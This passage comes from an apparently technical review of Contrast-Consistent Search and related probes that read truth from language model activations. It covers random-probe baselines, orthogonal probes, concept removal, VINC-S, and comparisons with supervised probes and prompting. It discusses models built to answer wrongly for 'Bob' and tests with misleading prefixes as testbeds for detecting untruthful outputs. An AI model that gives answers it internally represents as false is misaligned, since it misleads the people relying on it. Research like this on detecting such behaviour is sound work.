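This explanation fits the invented example well, but the evidence for it is a pattern across nine datasets, and COPA is the only one on which they identified the rival feature, sentiment. The principal components on SNLI suggest a different complication, which is that information about the answer lies along more than one component. The first and third components of the contrast differences each classify 77% of SNLI's answers correctly, while the best CCS seed reaches 90%. Some seeds may combine these components better than others.

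### Do different seeds find the same direction?

Roger's results look more favourable to CCS. Roger ran CCS with ten seeds on each dataset and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* concludes that CCS always finds roughly the same direction, at least on datasets where it has high accuracy. Roger considers even a similarity of 0.4 quite big, though it corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees.

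The reason is the number of dimensions. The UnifiedQA activations in this experiment have 1,024 entries. Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions have an average cosine similarity of zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1024}} \approx 0.03$$

A similarity of 0.4 is almost 13 standard deviations from zero, and the probability of getting one that large by chance is about $10^{-40}$. The probability would be even lower in GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions.

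Two probes can also be closer to a common direction than they are to each other. Suppose each probe is the sum of a shared direction $v$ and random noise perpendicular to $v$, and has cosine similarity $s$ with $v$. In a high-dimensional space, the noise in one probe is almost perpendicular to the noise in another, so the similarity between the two probes is about $s^2$. If two probes have a similarity of 0.4, each has a similarity of about 0.63 with $v$.

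However, CCS runs with different seeds should be more similar than chance whatever they learn, because they are all trained on the same activations and the confidence loss pulls them all towards directions with high variance. A better comparison would be the similarity between CCS and a different method trained on the same data, such as PCA, but Roger did not report this. If CCS runs were much closer to each other than to PCA, they would have to share something that PCA lacks.

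Roger's finding is compatible with the instability on SNLI, because Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, which leaves out many of the harder cases. Schouten and Bloem also found almost no variation in accuracy on most of their easy datasets.

If a rival feature is prominent enough, every seed could settle on nearly the same direction and still give wrong answers. Something like this happened when Farquhar and colleagues added Alice's stated opinion to the film reviews. The CCS seeds no longer split into two groups on Chinchilla, but they predicted her opinion. Comparing seeds can show that training is unstable, but not whether the feature CCS finds is truth.

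### Is the lowest-loss run the most accurate?

Keeping the run with the lowest loss out of ten improves accuracy only if runs with lower loss tend to be more accurate. Otherwise, the selected run is on average no better than a random one. Plotting each seed's loss against its accuracy for each dataset would test this directly, but none of the studies discussed here reports that comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

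Farquhar and colleagues provide the least encouraging evidence. Their first theorem implies that a probe of unrestricted form can achieve a perfect loss with any set of answers, right or wrong. Their random-word experiment on IMDB suggests that linear probes have the same problem. With many seeds, the probe sorted the reviews perfectly by "Banana" and "Shed" but was at chance on sentiment, although a plot of the activations showed that Chinchilla represented both the word and the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues don't report the loss of each run, but neither part of the loss penalizes a probe for following the word, so the ten-run rule could easily select such a probe.

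Roger found that high accuracy can also go with a high loss. A probe that gives every text the same probability $p$ has a loss of

$$p^2 + (2p - 1)^2$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.4$, where it equals 0.2. Such a probe is useless, yet trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on new questions while answering most of them correctly. Suppose a probe gives the true member of a pair a probability of 0.99 and the false member 0.9. The answer is right, because the true member scores higher, but the loss is 1.6. Roger concluded that the probes had severely overfitted the training data and become overconfident. If so, small differences in training loss between seeds may partly measure how well each probe fits accidents of the training set.

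Burns replied to Roger that accuracy matters quite a bit more than loss, and that splitting training and test data is not essential for an unsupervised method, because one can always train on the questions one wants answered. That is a reasonable defence of CCS as a way of clustering questions, but it doesn't help someone without labels choose between runs, since they can only compare the training losses.

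A result from Burns and colleagues weakly supports the rule. They used the same loss to choose between the encoder and decoder of each model that has both. For UnifiedQA, this led them to choose the encoder, where CCS scored 82.1%, compared with 81.0% on the decoder. With the misleading prefix, the encoder's lead grew to about ten points. Using the loss worked here, but choosing between two sets of activations is a different problem from choosing between seeds on one set.

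### VINC-S and the attempt to do without a random start

An alternative to running CCS many times is to replace its objective with one that can be solved directly. A team at EleutherAI and elsewhere developed such a method, VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision), in spring 2023 while trying to make CCS more robust. It adds two terms to the top-component method.

One criterion uses paraphrases. Rewording a statement shouldn't change whether it is true, so a good direction should give all versions of it similar scores. The other criterion uses labels, if there are any, and ranks directions higher if they separate the average true statement from the average false one.

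Let $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$ be the scores of the two members of a contrast pair, each averaged over its paraphrases. Let $V$ be the average variance of the scores within a set of paraphrases, and $D$ the gap between the mean scores of the labelled true and false statements. Up to constant factors, VINC-S chooses the direction of length one that maximizes

$$\alpha\left[\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) + \operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y})\right] - 2\gamma\operatorname{Cov}(\bar{X}, \bar{Y}) - \beta V + \delta D^2$$

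The researcher sets the four weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, each zero or positive. When $\alpha = \gamma$ and the other two are zero, the method becomes the top-component method applied to averaged paraphrases. When only $\delta$ is above zero, it becomes the difference-in-means method, which uses the line from the average false statement to the average true one.

Every term is quadratic in the entries of $\theta$, so the whole expression can be written as $\theta^\top A\,\theta$ for a symmetric matrix $A$. The best direction is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue, which a standard algorithm can compute without getting stuck in a local optimum. As with PCA, the sign of this direction is not determined.

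The paraphrase term could help against features that depend on wording, such as sentence length. It would help less against features like sentiment in COPA, because a sentence about an unpleasant event is still unpleasant when paraphrased.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob". EleutherAI trained the probes on Alice's easier questions and tested how well they ranked answers to Bob's harder ones. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, averaged over tasks and all layers. They are for one of two ways of producing the paraphrases.

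| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| VINC-S with the best weights | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | 0.630 |
| Top-component method | 0.611 |

EleutherAI describes the effects as small and the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. The VINC-S figure is also somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best settings found in a search over many weights. Someone without labels would have no obvious way to find those weights, so they would have to choose them arbitrarily, even though VINC-S removes the arbitrary choice of a seed.

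The best settings all included the variance term and left out the negation-consistency term, $-2\operatorname{Cov}(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$, which lowered average performance across all layers. This is hard to reconcile with Schouten and Bloem's results at the full stop, where an objective with only that term succeeded on three datasets on which PCA failed. The models, tasks and tests all differ, and EleutherAI warns that its contrast pairs were unlike the text used to fine-tune the models. Whether a consistency term helps may depend on what else varies in the activations.

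EleutherAI criticizes CCS for varying between runs, but did not include CCS in these tests. The closest substitute is Mallen and colleagues' earlier comparison, in which CCS and the top-component method did equally well when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. VINC-S would therefore probably have beaten CCS by a few hundredths at most. VINC-S's stability is a more certain advantage, but the top-component method was already stable without paraphrases, labels or extra weights.

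## Does CCS beat a probe that was never trained?

CCS beats an untrained probe, but untrained probes can be quite accurate. Before training, a CCS probe is a random direction in the space of activations. In March 2023, Roger measured how well such random directions separate true texts from false ones, and on some easy datasets they averaged 75% accuracy. Burns and colleagues had not run this test. Readers who compared CCS with the 50% expected from guessing were therefore using too low a baseline.

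*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* covers two of the original six models. Roger chose UnifiedQA because CCS does best on it, and GPT-J because it was trained only to predict the next token, like the models he cares about most. He used ten seeds and modified the original code, which he says contained major bugs. He included only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. This filter is sensible because CCS can't find information the activations don't contain, but it also selects datasets on which truth is easy to read from the activations, where a random probe is most likely to do well.

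### Where the 75% comes from

The sign choice gives a random probe a small advantage. Suppose a classifier flips a coin for each of $n$ test questions. Its accuracy $A$ averages 50%, but will usually land a little above or below. If it lands below, the researcher swaps the two labels and reports $1-A$. The expected score is then

$$E[\max(A,\,1-A)] \approx \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

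This comes to 52.0% with the 400 test questions that Burns and colleagues had for most datasets, and 52.8% with COPA's 200. So the sign choice alone accounts for about two of the 25 points.

The advantage grows if the researcher also picks the best of several attempts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), for example, reports the highest CCS accuracy over all layers and both signs, which is 53% on the Alpaca benchmark. If a coin-flipping classifier made 30 independent attempts at 400 test questions and was scored the same way, its best accuracy would average about 56%. That figure is probably too high for this experiment, because neighbouring layers are far from independent and the test set may have been larger, but 53% is still hard to distinguish from chance.

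The other 23 points must come from the activations. If the answer affects many entries of the activation, almost any direction will pick up some of it. An idealized example shows how strong the effect has to be. Let each contrast difference be the sum of a truth part, which is $\mu$ or $-\mu$ depending on the answer, and bell-shaped noise that spreads evenly over all $d$ dimensions with total variance $N$. Along a random direction, the truth part shrinks to a typical size of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, but the noise shrinks to $\sqrt{N/d}$, so the number of dimensions cancels. With $\rho = \|\mu\|/\sqrt{N}$, the average accuracy after the sign choice is

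$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan \rho}{\pi}$$

| Truth's share of the total variance | Average accuracy of a random probe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |

In this example, a 75% average means that truth accounts for half the variance in the contrast differences. Real noise is concentrated in fewer directions, which would change the figures, but truth must still be very prominent for a random direction to do so well. PCA would easily find the truth direction in the example, since no other direction has nearly as much variance. Datasets on which random probes reach 75% are therefore poor tests for differences between CCS and PCA, because any reasonable method should succeed on them.

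The random probes in the example average 75%, but their individual accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so the best of ten would average about 95%. Identifying the best one would require labels. CCS finds a good direction without labels and needs them only to determine the sign.

In a reply to Roger, Burns similarly argued that going from 75% to 95% accuracy is a large improvement even in the settings where random probes do best, because it cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. This shows that training adds a lot on these datasets, but not how much the consistency loss adds, because Roger did not run PCA alongside CCS. On the original benchmark, switching from PCA to CCS removed only about a sixth of the errors on UnifiedQA.

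Burns also doubted that random probes would do this well on most models and datasets, and recalled one narrow test where they scored close to chance. Roger's filter excludes the harder datasets, so we can't tell from these experiments whether Burns was right. Burns accepted that future work should report the random probe, and Farquhar and colleagues used it as their lower baseline.

In an ablation, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with the consistency loss alone. These averaged 60% to 70%, depending on the dataset, which is modestly above 50%. An untrained probe might do as well on easy datasets such as cities and Amazon, but their comparison doesn't include one.

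### Twenty perpendicular probes

Even though random directions do so well, CCS finds something that the datasets share rather than a different quirk of each one. Roger trained a single CCS probe on all the datasets a model could solve, and it was about as accurate as separate probes for each dataset. Burns and colleagues had found the same on their larger benchmark, with 71.5% accuracy for joint training and 71.2% for separate training. Roger and Burns agree that what the datasets share need not be what the model believes.

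Next, Roger asked whether the direction is unique. The test, which Nora Belrose suggested, runs CCS repeatedly and requires each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones:

$$\theta_n^\top \theta_k = 0 \quad \text{for every } k < n$$

Each new probe can't use the earlier probes' directions at all. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, the first probe reached 92% accuracy and the second 91%. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds.

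*Null It Out* (2020) used an earlier, supervised version of this procedure. It trains a classifier to detect an attribute that should stay hidden, such as gender, removes the classifier's direction from the data, and repeats. One round is usually not enough, because several directions can each capture part of the attribute. Roger found that logistic regression left about as much information behind as CCS did, so this weakness is not specific to unsupervised training.

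Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and it might be hard to find the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs. Burns had hoped in 2022 that truth would be one of only a few candidates, so a few bits of information would be enough to identify it. Choosing one of 20 directions takes between four and five bits. But Roger noted that sums of these directions are often good probes too. If a sum can include or exclude each of the 20 directions, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, and choosing one takes 20 bits.

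That count treats every direction as a separate candidate. If all million combinations give the same answers, someone who only wants the answers has no reason to prefer one over another.

### Removing a single direction

Roger's next experiment seems to contradict the previous one. It takes the mean activation of the true texts, subtracts the mean of the false texts, and removes the resulting direction from the data. With $\Delta$ the difference scaled to length one, each activation $x$ becomes

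$$\hat{x} = x - (x^\top \Delta)\,\Delta$$

Removing this one direction eliminated everything a linear probe could use, and both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Removing 19 directions found by CCS had made little difference.

A three-dimensional version of an example from Roger's discussion with readers shows how both results can hold. Let every true text have the activation $(1, 1, 1)$ and every false text $(-1, -1, -1)$. A probe that reads only the first, second or third entry is always right, and these three probes are perpendicular to each other. The difference between the means points along $(1, 1, 1)$. All three probes use the same information, which lies entirely along that direction, so removing it turns every activation into $(0, 0, 0)$ and none of them can tell true texts from false ones.

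The 20 probes are perpendicular to each other, so they cannot all be close to $\Delta$, the direction between the means. Their squared cosine similarities with $\Delta$ add up to at most one. If all 20 are equally close to $\Delta$, each has a similarity of at most $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$, which is an angle of at least 77 degrees. Probes at such angles still have an accuracy of about 90%, which is consistent with the high scores of the random probes.

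The collapse to chance follows mostly from algebra. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss, such as the one logistic regression uses, than a constant prediction. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean. If the means coincide, the predictor's output is the same at both, so always predicting that output does at least as well. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) uses this theorem to explain why the difference between the means is the direction to remove when there are two classes.

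But the theorem is about loss, and a probe can still be accurate when true and false texts have the same mean score. Suppose nine of every ten true texts score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine of every ten false texts score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both means are zero, but the sign of the score gives the right answer 90% of the time. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which proposed removing the difference between the means in one step, acknowledges this weakness to outliers but finds that the method works better in practice than repeated removal. Roger's result also shows that the outliers in UnifiedQA and GPT-J activations aren't severe enough to keep a probe accurate after the removal.

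$\Delta$ may not be the best direction for a probe, even if it contains all the linearly available information about truth, as Roger described it. Suppose the first entry of an activation is $y$, which is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and the second is $3y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The first entry alone classifies perfectly. The difference between the means points along $(1, 3)$, and a probe in that direction is right only 63% of the time because it gives most of its weight to the noisy entry. Yet removing that direction leaves only noise. CCS only looks for a direction that separates the texts, so it can classify well without finding the direction whose removal stops all other probes from working. Its failure to find that direction does make it a poor tool for deleting a concept from a model, as both Roger and Burns say.

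### One feature or many?

Burns interpreted the 20 probes differently from Roger. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, many different planes can pass between them. The 20 probes could all be such planes, expressing the same feature. Burns cared about how many directions give different answers.

Roger's summary describes the perpendicular probes as "using completely different information", which can't be right in the ordinary sense. Perpendicular weights don't make the probes' scores independent, and two probes that are each 91% accurate must agree on at least 82% of the questions.

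Principal components show the difference, because they are perpendicular and their scores are also uncorrelated. Schouten and Bloem tested the first five components of the contrast differences at the answer token. On the five datasets where CCS was most reliable, the first component was 87% to 100% accurate, and the other four ranged from 41% to 67%. When the first component nearly matches the right answers, the others must be nearly uncorrelated with those answers, so most of them are close to useless. The scores of Roger's probes did not have to be uncorrelated, so each probe could match the same answers.

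Linear probes can fall to chance after $\Delta$ is removed even when two unrelated features track the right answer. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence than Burns thought for there being just one truth-like feature, functionally speaking. Suppose two features each match the right answer on 80% of questions and make their mistakes independently. Both contribute equally to the difference between the means, which points along $(1, 1)$. Removing it leaves only the difference between the two features, which is zero when they agree and equally likely to be positive or negative when they disagree, whatever the answer, so linear probes do no better than chance. A reader of Roger's post reported a similar simulation and suggested that the collapse might reflect linear algebra more than language models. Roger agreed that nothing about it was specific to neural networks.

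So neither the 20 accurate probes nor the collapse proves whether there is one feature or many. Knowing how often the 20 probes agree would help, but Roger didn't report it. Even if they always agreed on one kind of data, they might disagree on another.

Schouten and Bloem found a case of this kind in statements about which country a city is in, some affirmative ("is in") and some negated ("is not in"). One direction in Llama-2-7b's activations separated true statements from false ones. A second, perpendicular direction tracked whether the statement would be true without its "not". These two features always give the same answer on affirmative statements and opposite answers on negated ones, so no test on affirmative statements alone could distinguish them. A similar ambiguity could exist among Roger's 20 probes.

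Later work has explored both possibilities. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) treats a set of perpendicular directions, and all their sums with non-negative weights, as representing one concept of truth, which is close to Burns's view. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studies how much of truth a single direction can capture in small language models, and finds that a full linear probe's advantage over a single direction grows with the share of facts that the model can't produce. Roger's datasets, on which supervised probes reach 90%, probably favour the idea of a single direction.

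Burns proposed looking for a better direction without labels by letting CCS sort the texts into two groups, then taking the difference between the groups' means. If CCS makes its mistakes at random and is 92% accurate, 8% of each group belongs in the other, and the difference between the means shrinks to 84% of its true length but keeps its direction. Real mistakes are more common near the boundary, so the result would tilt towards the CCS direction. The procedure closely resembles one round of k-means starting from CCS's groups, so if it worked, the improvement would come from a step that doesn't use the consistency loss.

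### Loss on new questions

Burns and colleagues illustrated CCS with a histogram of its answers on COPA, using UnifiedQA, in which most probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They had forgotten to mention that these were training questions, and later corrected the omission. Roger's histogram for test questions had a bump around 0.5.

The histogram shows the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, so a value near 0.5 can come from a confident probe as well as an unsure one. If the probe gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and the opposite answer 0.95, the average is 0.52. The probe is then confident that both answers are true, which the consistency loss is meant to prevent.

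On some datasets, the trained CCS probe had a higher loss on test questions than the 0.2 that a probe gets by giving every text a probability of 0.4. Those two values come from expanding the loss of a constant answer $p$:

$$p^2 + (2p-1)^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 1$$

The slope, $10p - 4$, is zero at $p = 0.4$, where the loss is 0.2. (Roger's footnote has $2p^2$ in place of $2p$ inside the bracket, a misprint that would put the minimum elsewhere.)

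A few bad pairs can raise the average loss to that level. A pair with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9 has a loss of 1.6, so if one pair in eight is like this and the rest are perfect, the average is 0.2. Overfitting is unsurprising on COPA, which has only 300 training questions for a probe with 1,024 weights. Removing the original code's small weight decay made the test loss much worse, and Roger recommended more data or stronger regularization.

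The best constant is 0.4, not 0.5, because lowering $p$ a little from 0.5 reduces the confidence loss faster than it raises the consistency loss. Raising $p$ by the same amount makes both losses worse. The symmetric confidence loss of Farquhar and colleagues removes this downward bias. The table compares the total loss under the original and symmetric versions for mirror-image pairs.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Total, original | Total, symmetric |
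|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.65 |

The original loss penalizes a probe more than twice as much for calling both answers true as for calling both false. The symmetric version makes these penalties equal. Its best constant outputs are 0.4 and 0.6, both with a loss of 0.2, so the correction wouldn't have made Roger's benchmark any easier to beat. It probably has little effect on accuracy either, because the bias term can absorb a general downward shift and then cancels in the prediction. Schouten and Bloem use the symmetric form, but *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, still uses the original.

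Burns argued that accuracy matters more than loss. This holds for sorting a fixed set of questions, where a high loss does no harm if the groups are right, though another reader objected that most papers on unsupervised learning use a test set. The high test loss still undermines the original explanation of why CCS works. CCS was supposed to recognize truth by its consistency, but the probe breaks the consistency rule on many new questions while still answering most of them correctly. Roger concluded that the strength of CCS is finding which parts of the activation space carry information about the answer, which PCA can also do.

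## How does CCS compare with labelled probes and with asking the model?

CCS is usually more accurate than simple prompting, but much less accurate than a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues compared them on the same ten datasets and found these average accuracies, in percent. The averages exclude T0, which had already been trained on most of the datasets.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
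|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The supervised probe is 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, a gap about six times CCS's lead over the top-component method. The probe gets 16% of the questions wrong, compared with 29% for CCS. On these datasets, correct labels improve accuracy far more than a better unsupervised objective does.

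CCS's average lead of 4 points over calibrated zero-shot prompting depends heavily on T5, where the lead is 12.7 points. On the other four models it averages just under 2 points. CCS gains most on T5 and GPT-J, which barely beat chance when asked directly. So the average lead partly reflects how badly some models of that period answered questions.

Prompting is more accurate than CCS by 2.2 points on RoBERTa and by 12.9 on T0, where it matches the supervised probe. Training one CCS probe on all the datasets together raised CCS's accuracy on T0 from 77.6% to 84.8%, still well below prompting. Prompting's lead on RoBERTa may be partly due to the fine-tuning on labelled sentence pairs that made prompting possible, but DeBERTa had the same fine-tuning and CCS beat prompting on that model.

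Burns and colleagues also tested a case in which a model's output should be almost useless. DeBERTa was originally trained to fill in hidden words, so when no words are hidden, its output mostly repeats the input. They used DeBERTa without the fine-tuning, hid no words, and put "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end. On Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7%, while a version of calibrated zero-shot adapted to this setting reached 71.6%. The activations can therefore contain an answer that is hard to get from the output. This is a weaker finding than a model's output contradicting an answer in its activations, because nobody would normally prompt DeBERTa this way.

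### What calibration assumes

Calibration adds 4.4 points to zero-shot accuracy on average, but it relies on these datasets having equal numbers of each answer. If the true share of positive answers is $\pi$, forcing an even split limits the accuracy to

$$1 - |\pi - 0.5|$$

With 90% positive answers, even a model that ranks every question perfectly can then score at most 60%, while always answering "positive" would score 90%. Someone with unlabelled questions usually doesn't know $\pi$. The calibrated figure is therefore the fairer comparison for CCS on a balanced benchmark, but it may be a poor estimate of prompting accuracy on other datasets.

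CCS also benefits from balance, though less directly, because its threshold of zero works better when the groups are similar in size. A later experiment, described below, tested how much this matters.

### Does CCS survive a misleading prompt?

A more ambitious claim for CCS is that it works even when a model's answers are wrong. To test this, Burns and colleagues put the list of questions with absurd answers before each prompt. They expected the models to imitate the wrong answers while still representing the right ones internally. Most models' answers hardly changed. GPT-J's calibrated accuracy rose by about three points, and only UnifiedQA's fell sharply.

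| Method | UnifiedQA, ordinary | UnifiedQA, with prefix | Mean of five models, ordinary | Mean of five models, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 80.4 | 70.9 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
| CCS | 82.1 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Top-component method | 78.8 | 76.7 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| Bimodal search | 80.0 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Supervised probe | 89.8 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

The figures here for the two simple methods come from a different version of the paper than the earlier ones, which were ordinary means of 69.2% and 69.8%. The CCS figures are the same in both versions. Switching versions nearly halves CCS's lead over the top-component method, from 2.0 points to 1.1, which is another reason to give that lead little weight.

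With the prefix, prompting lost 9.5 points on UnifiedQA, while CCS gained 1.7. But bimodal search gained 3.4 and the top-component method lost only 2.1, so the consistency loss can't explain why CCS held up. The part of the model that the probe reads seems to matter more. These CCS results use UnifiedQA's encoder. On the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS lost 7.5 points, nearly as much as prompting.

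The prefix may not have misled UnifiedQA in the intended sense either. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the drop may have come from the strange format rather than the false content. They also looked at the words to which UnifiedQA gave the highest probability after a film review. The top words were "positive" and "negative" without the prefix, but many were numbers once it was added, perhaps because several answers in the prefix are numbers. Burns and colleagues took this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. It looks more like distraction than a switch to calling good reviews bad, so the experiment is weak evidence about lying.

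### How good a ceiling is the supervised probe?

The labelled probe, which Burns and colleagues describe as "the ceiling of all possible methods", is only a rough ceiling, and their version may be too low. For GPT-J, they fit the probe's 8,192 weights to 600 questions in most datasets, each in about nine wordings. A probe with so many weights can fit chance patterns in the training questions, so more labels or stronger regularization might raise its test accuracy above 83.7%.

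Farquhar and colleagues report the labelled probe's accuracy on the same questions it was trained on. The gap between CCS and the labelled probe in their plots therefore overstates how much labels would help on new questions.

A bigger difficulty is that the ceiling assumes correct labels, and the main reason to want an unsupervised method is that people can't supply them. Farquhar and colleagues add that a label records what people think is true, and that there is no agreed procedure for establishing what a model knows. They leave open whether supervised or unsupervised methods face the harder problem.

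*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives an example of poor human labels. The task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators averaged 60% on the test questions, and only 53.8% of their training labels were correct. Fine-tuning a language model on correct labels gave 80.5%, and fine-tuning it on its own labels gave 79.7%. An unsupervised method can therefore do about as well as training on correct labels on a task where human labels are little better than guessing, although the method used here was not CCS or any other probe.

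### Labels from easier questions

When the real task has no labels, a more realistic alternative to CCS is a probe trained on easier questions that people can label. The probe must still work when the questions get harder and when the model stops giving true answers. Mallen and colleagues designed their models to test both conditions by having them answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob".

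Bob's questions can show whether a probe has learned the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, but Alice's can't, because on her questions the two are the same.

The table shows the percentage of the gap between Bob's knowledge and Alice's that each probe recovered. The easy questions are the easiest quarter of each dataset, and the hard questions are the hardest quarter. In arithmetic, for instance, problems with larger numbers count as harder.

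| Probe | Labels | Contrast pairs | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Alice's to Bob's, all difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | No | 68 | 81 |
| Difference in means | Yes | No | 69 | 76 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | No | 60 | 73 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | 75 | 89 |
| Difference in means | Yes | Yes | 72 | 85 |
| CCS | Only for the sign | Yes | 54 | 66 |
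| Top-component method | Only for the sign | Yes | 54 | 66 |

CCS and the top-component method score the same on both tests, and every labelled probe scores higher. On the harder test, the best labelled probe has an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, and 54% of the gap corresponds to about 0.71. All seven probes avoid some of Bob's errors, so even the unsupervised ones find something other than the model's next answer.

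Results varied widely between datasets. On classifying the sentiment of reviews, CCS recovered 93% of the gap, slightly more than any labelled probe. On judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, it recovered 35%, compared with 86% for logistic regression on contrast pairs. On addition, the top-component method recovered the most of any method, 92%, compared with 87% for the best labelled probe.

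Contrast pairs help labelled probes too. Logistic regression recovers 7 or 8 points more with them than without them. This fits Scott Emmons's view that the pairs account for much of CCS's performance, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the probes with pairs also use a different token and have twice as many inputs.

Labelled probes do have a weakness that the unsupervised ones mostly lack. In later layers, they sometimes follow the answer the model is about to give, so the choice of layer matters. Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer $l$ at which the probe's score $A(l)$ on ordinary validation questions satisfies

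$$A(l) - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(A_{\max} - 0.5)$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the best score at any layer. If the best is 0.90, the rule takes the first layer that reaches 0.88. CCS and the top-component method rarely switched to Bob's errors at any layer, and their scores on Alice's easy questions predicted their scores on Bob's hard ones well. A user could therefore check such a probe on easy questions and have some idea of how it would do on hard ones. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method with the same tendency.

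This advantage disappears if the wording varies. In a further test on Mistral-7B, Mallen and colleagues gave each question one of at least ten templates at random. They then tried a second varied set in which every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. These are the percentages of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions:

| Probe | One template | Varied templates | Varied templates, same final question |
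|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | 87 | 83 | 65 |
| Difference in means on pairs | 87 | 71 | 78 |
| CCS | 67 | −1 | 52 |
| Top-component method | 59 | 6 | 64 |
| CCS, trained on both characters' questions | 23 | −5 | 39 |
| Top-component method, trained on both | 35 | −5 | 67 |

With varied templates, CCS and the top-component method recover almost nothing, while the labelled probes still work. A plausible reason is that differences in wording become more prominent than truth, and a probe can learn to ignore them only from labels. Asking the same final question each time largely fixes the problem. The top-component method then recovers 67% without any information about which character to trust, slightly more than labelled logistic regression, though this result is from a single model.

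Results from the Alice and Bob models can't show what would happen if a model never tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues mention that a model's answers might match the truth only on questions that people can check. A probe trained on those questions could learn the model's rule for answering them and still appear correct on every available label.

### Newer models and better ways of asking

Few studies compare CCS or PCA probes with prompting on recent models. Even research on CCS itself often uses older models. For example, Schouten and Bloem's 2025 experiments used Llama-2-7b, from 2023. The newer comparisons below use open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems of 2026.

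*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested Meta's Llama 3 models, before any training as assistants, on three tasks: checking solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). Asking the models directly often did no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimized prompt. CCS did better on the first two tasks, but a more elaborate method that uses the model's own answers did far better still.

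That method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable. It starts with a few randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, shows the model the other labelled examples, and asks for the missing label. It keeps labels that make the whole set easier to predict and repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both counted as true. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels. The accuracies are in percent:

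| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (ordinary human labels) |

ICM nearly matches training on correct labels on the first two tasks and beats training on human labels on the third. CCS trails ICM by 10 to 28 points, even when its best layer is used. The methods differ in more than their unsupervised objectives, because ICM changes the model's weights and CCS trains only a linear probe. Still, the results suggest that the 2022 zero-shot baseline understated how useful a model's own answers can be.

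Removing logical consistency from ICM often left the best achievable accuracy unchanged but made the results more variable, because the search sometimes gave every example the same label. This happened almost every time on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA. Schouten and Bloem's ablation of CCS gave a similar result. The consistency loss added little to average accuracy but made results more stable on some datasets.

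*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for detecting errors in text that a model has written itself. It covers two Llama and two Qwen3 models, all trained to follow instructions. It compares CCS with asking the model to state its confidence in words, asking it to judge its own answer as true or false, and SAPLMA, a classifier trained on labelled activations. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in percent, averaged here over the four models, where 50 is chance.

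| Task | Stated confidence | Self-evaluation | CCS | SAPLMA (labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 64.5 | 72.7 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
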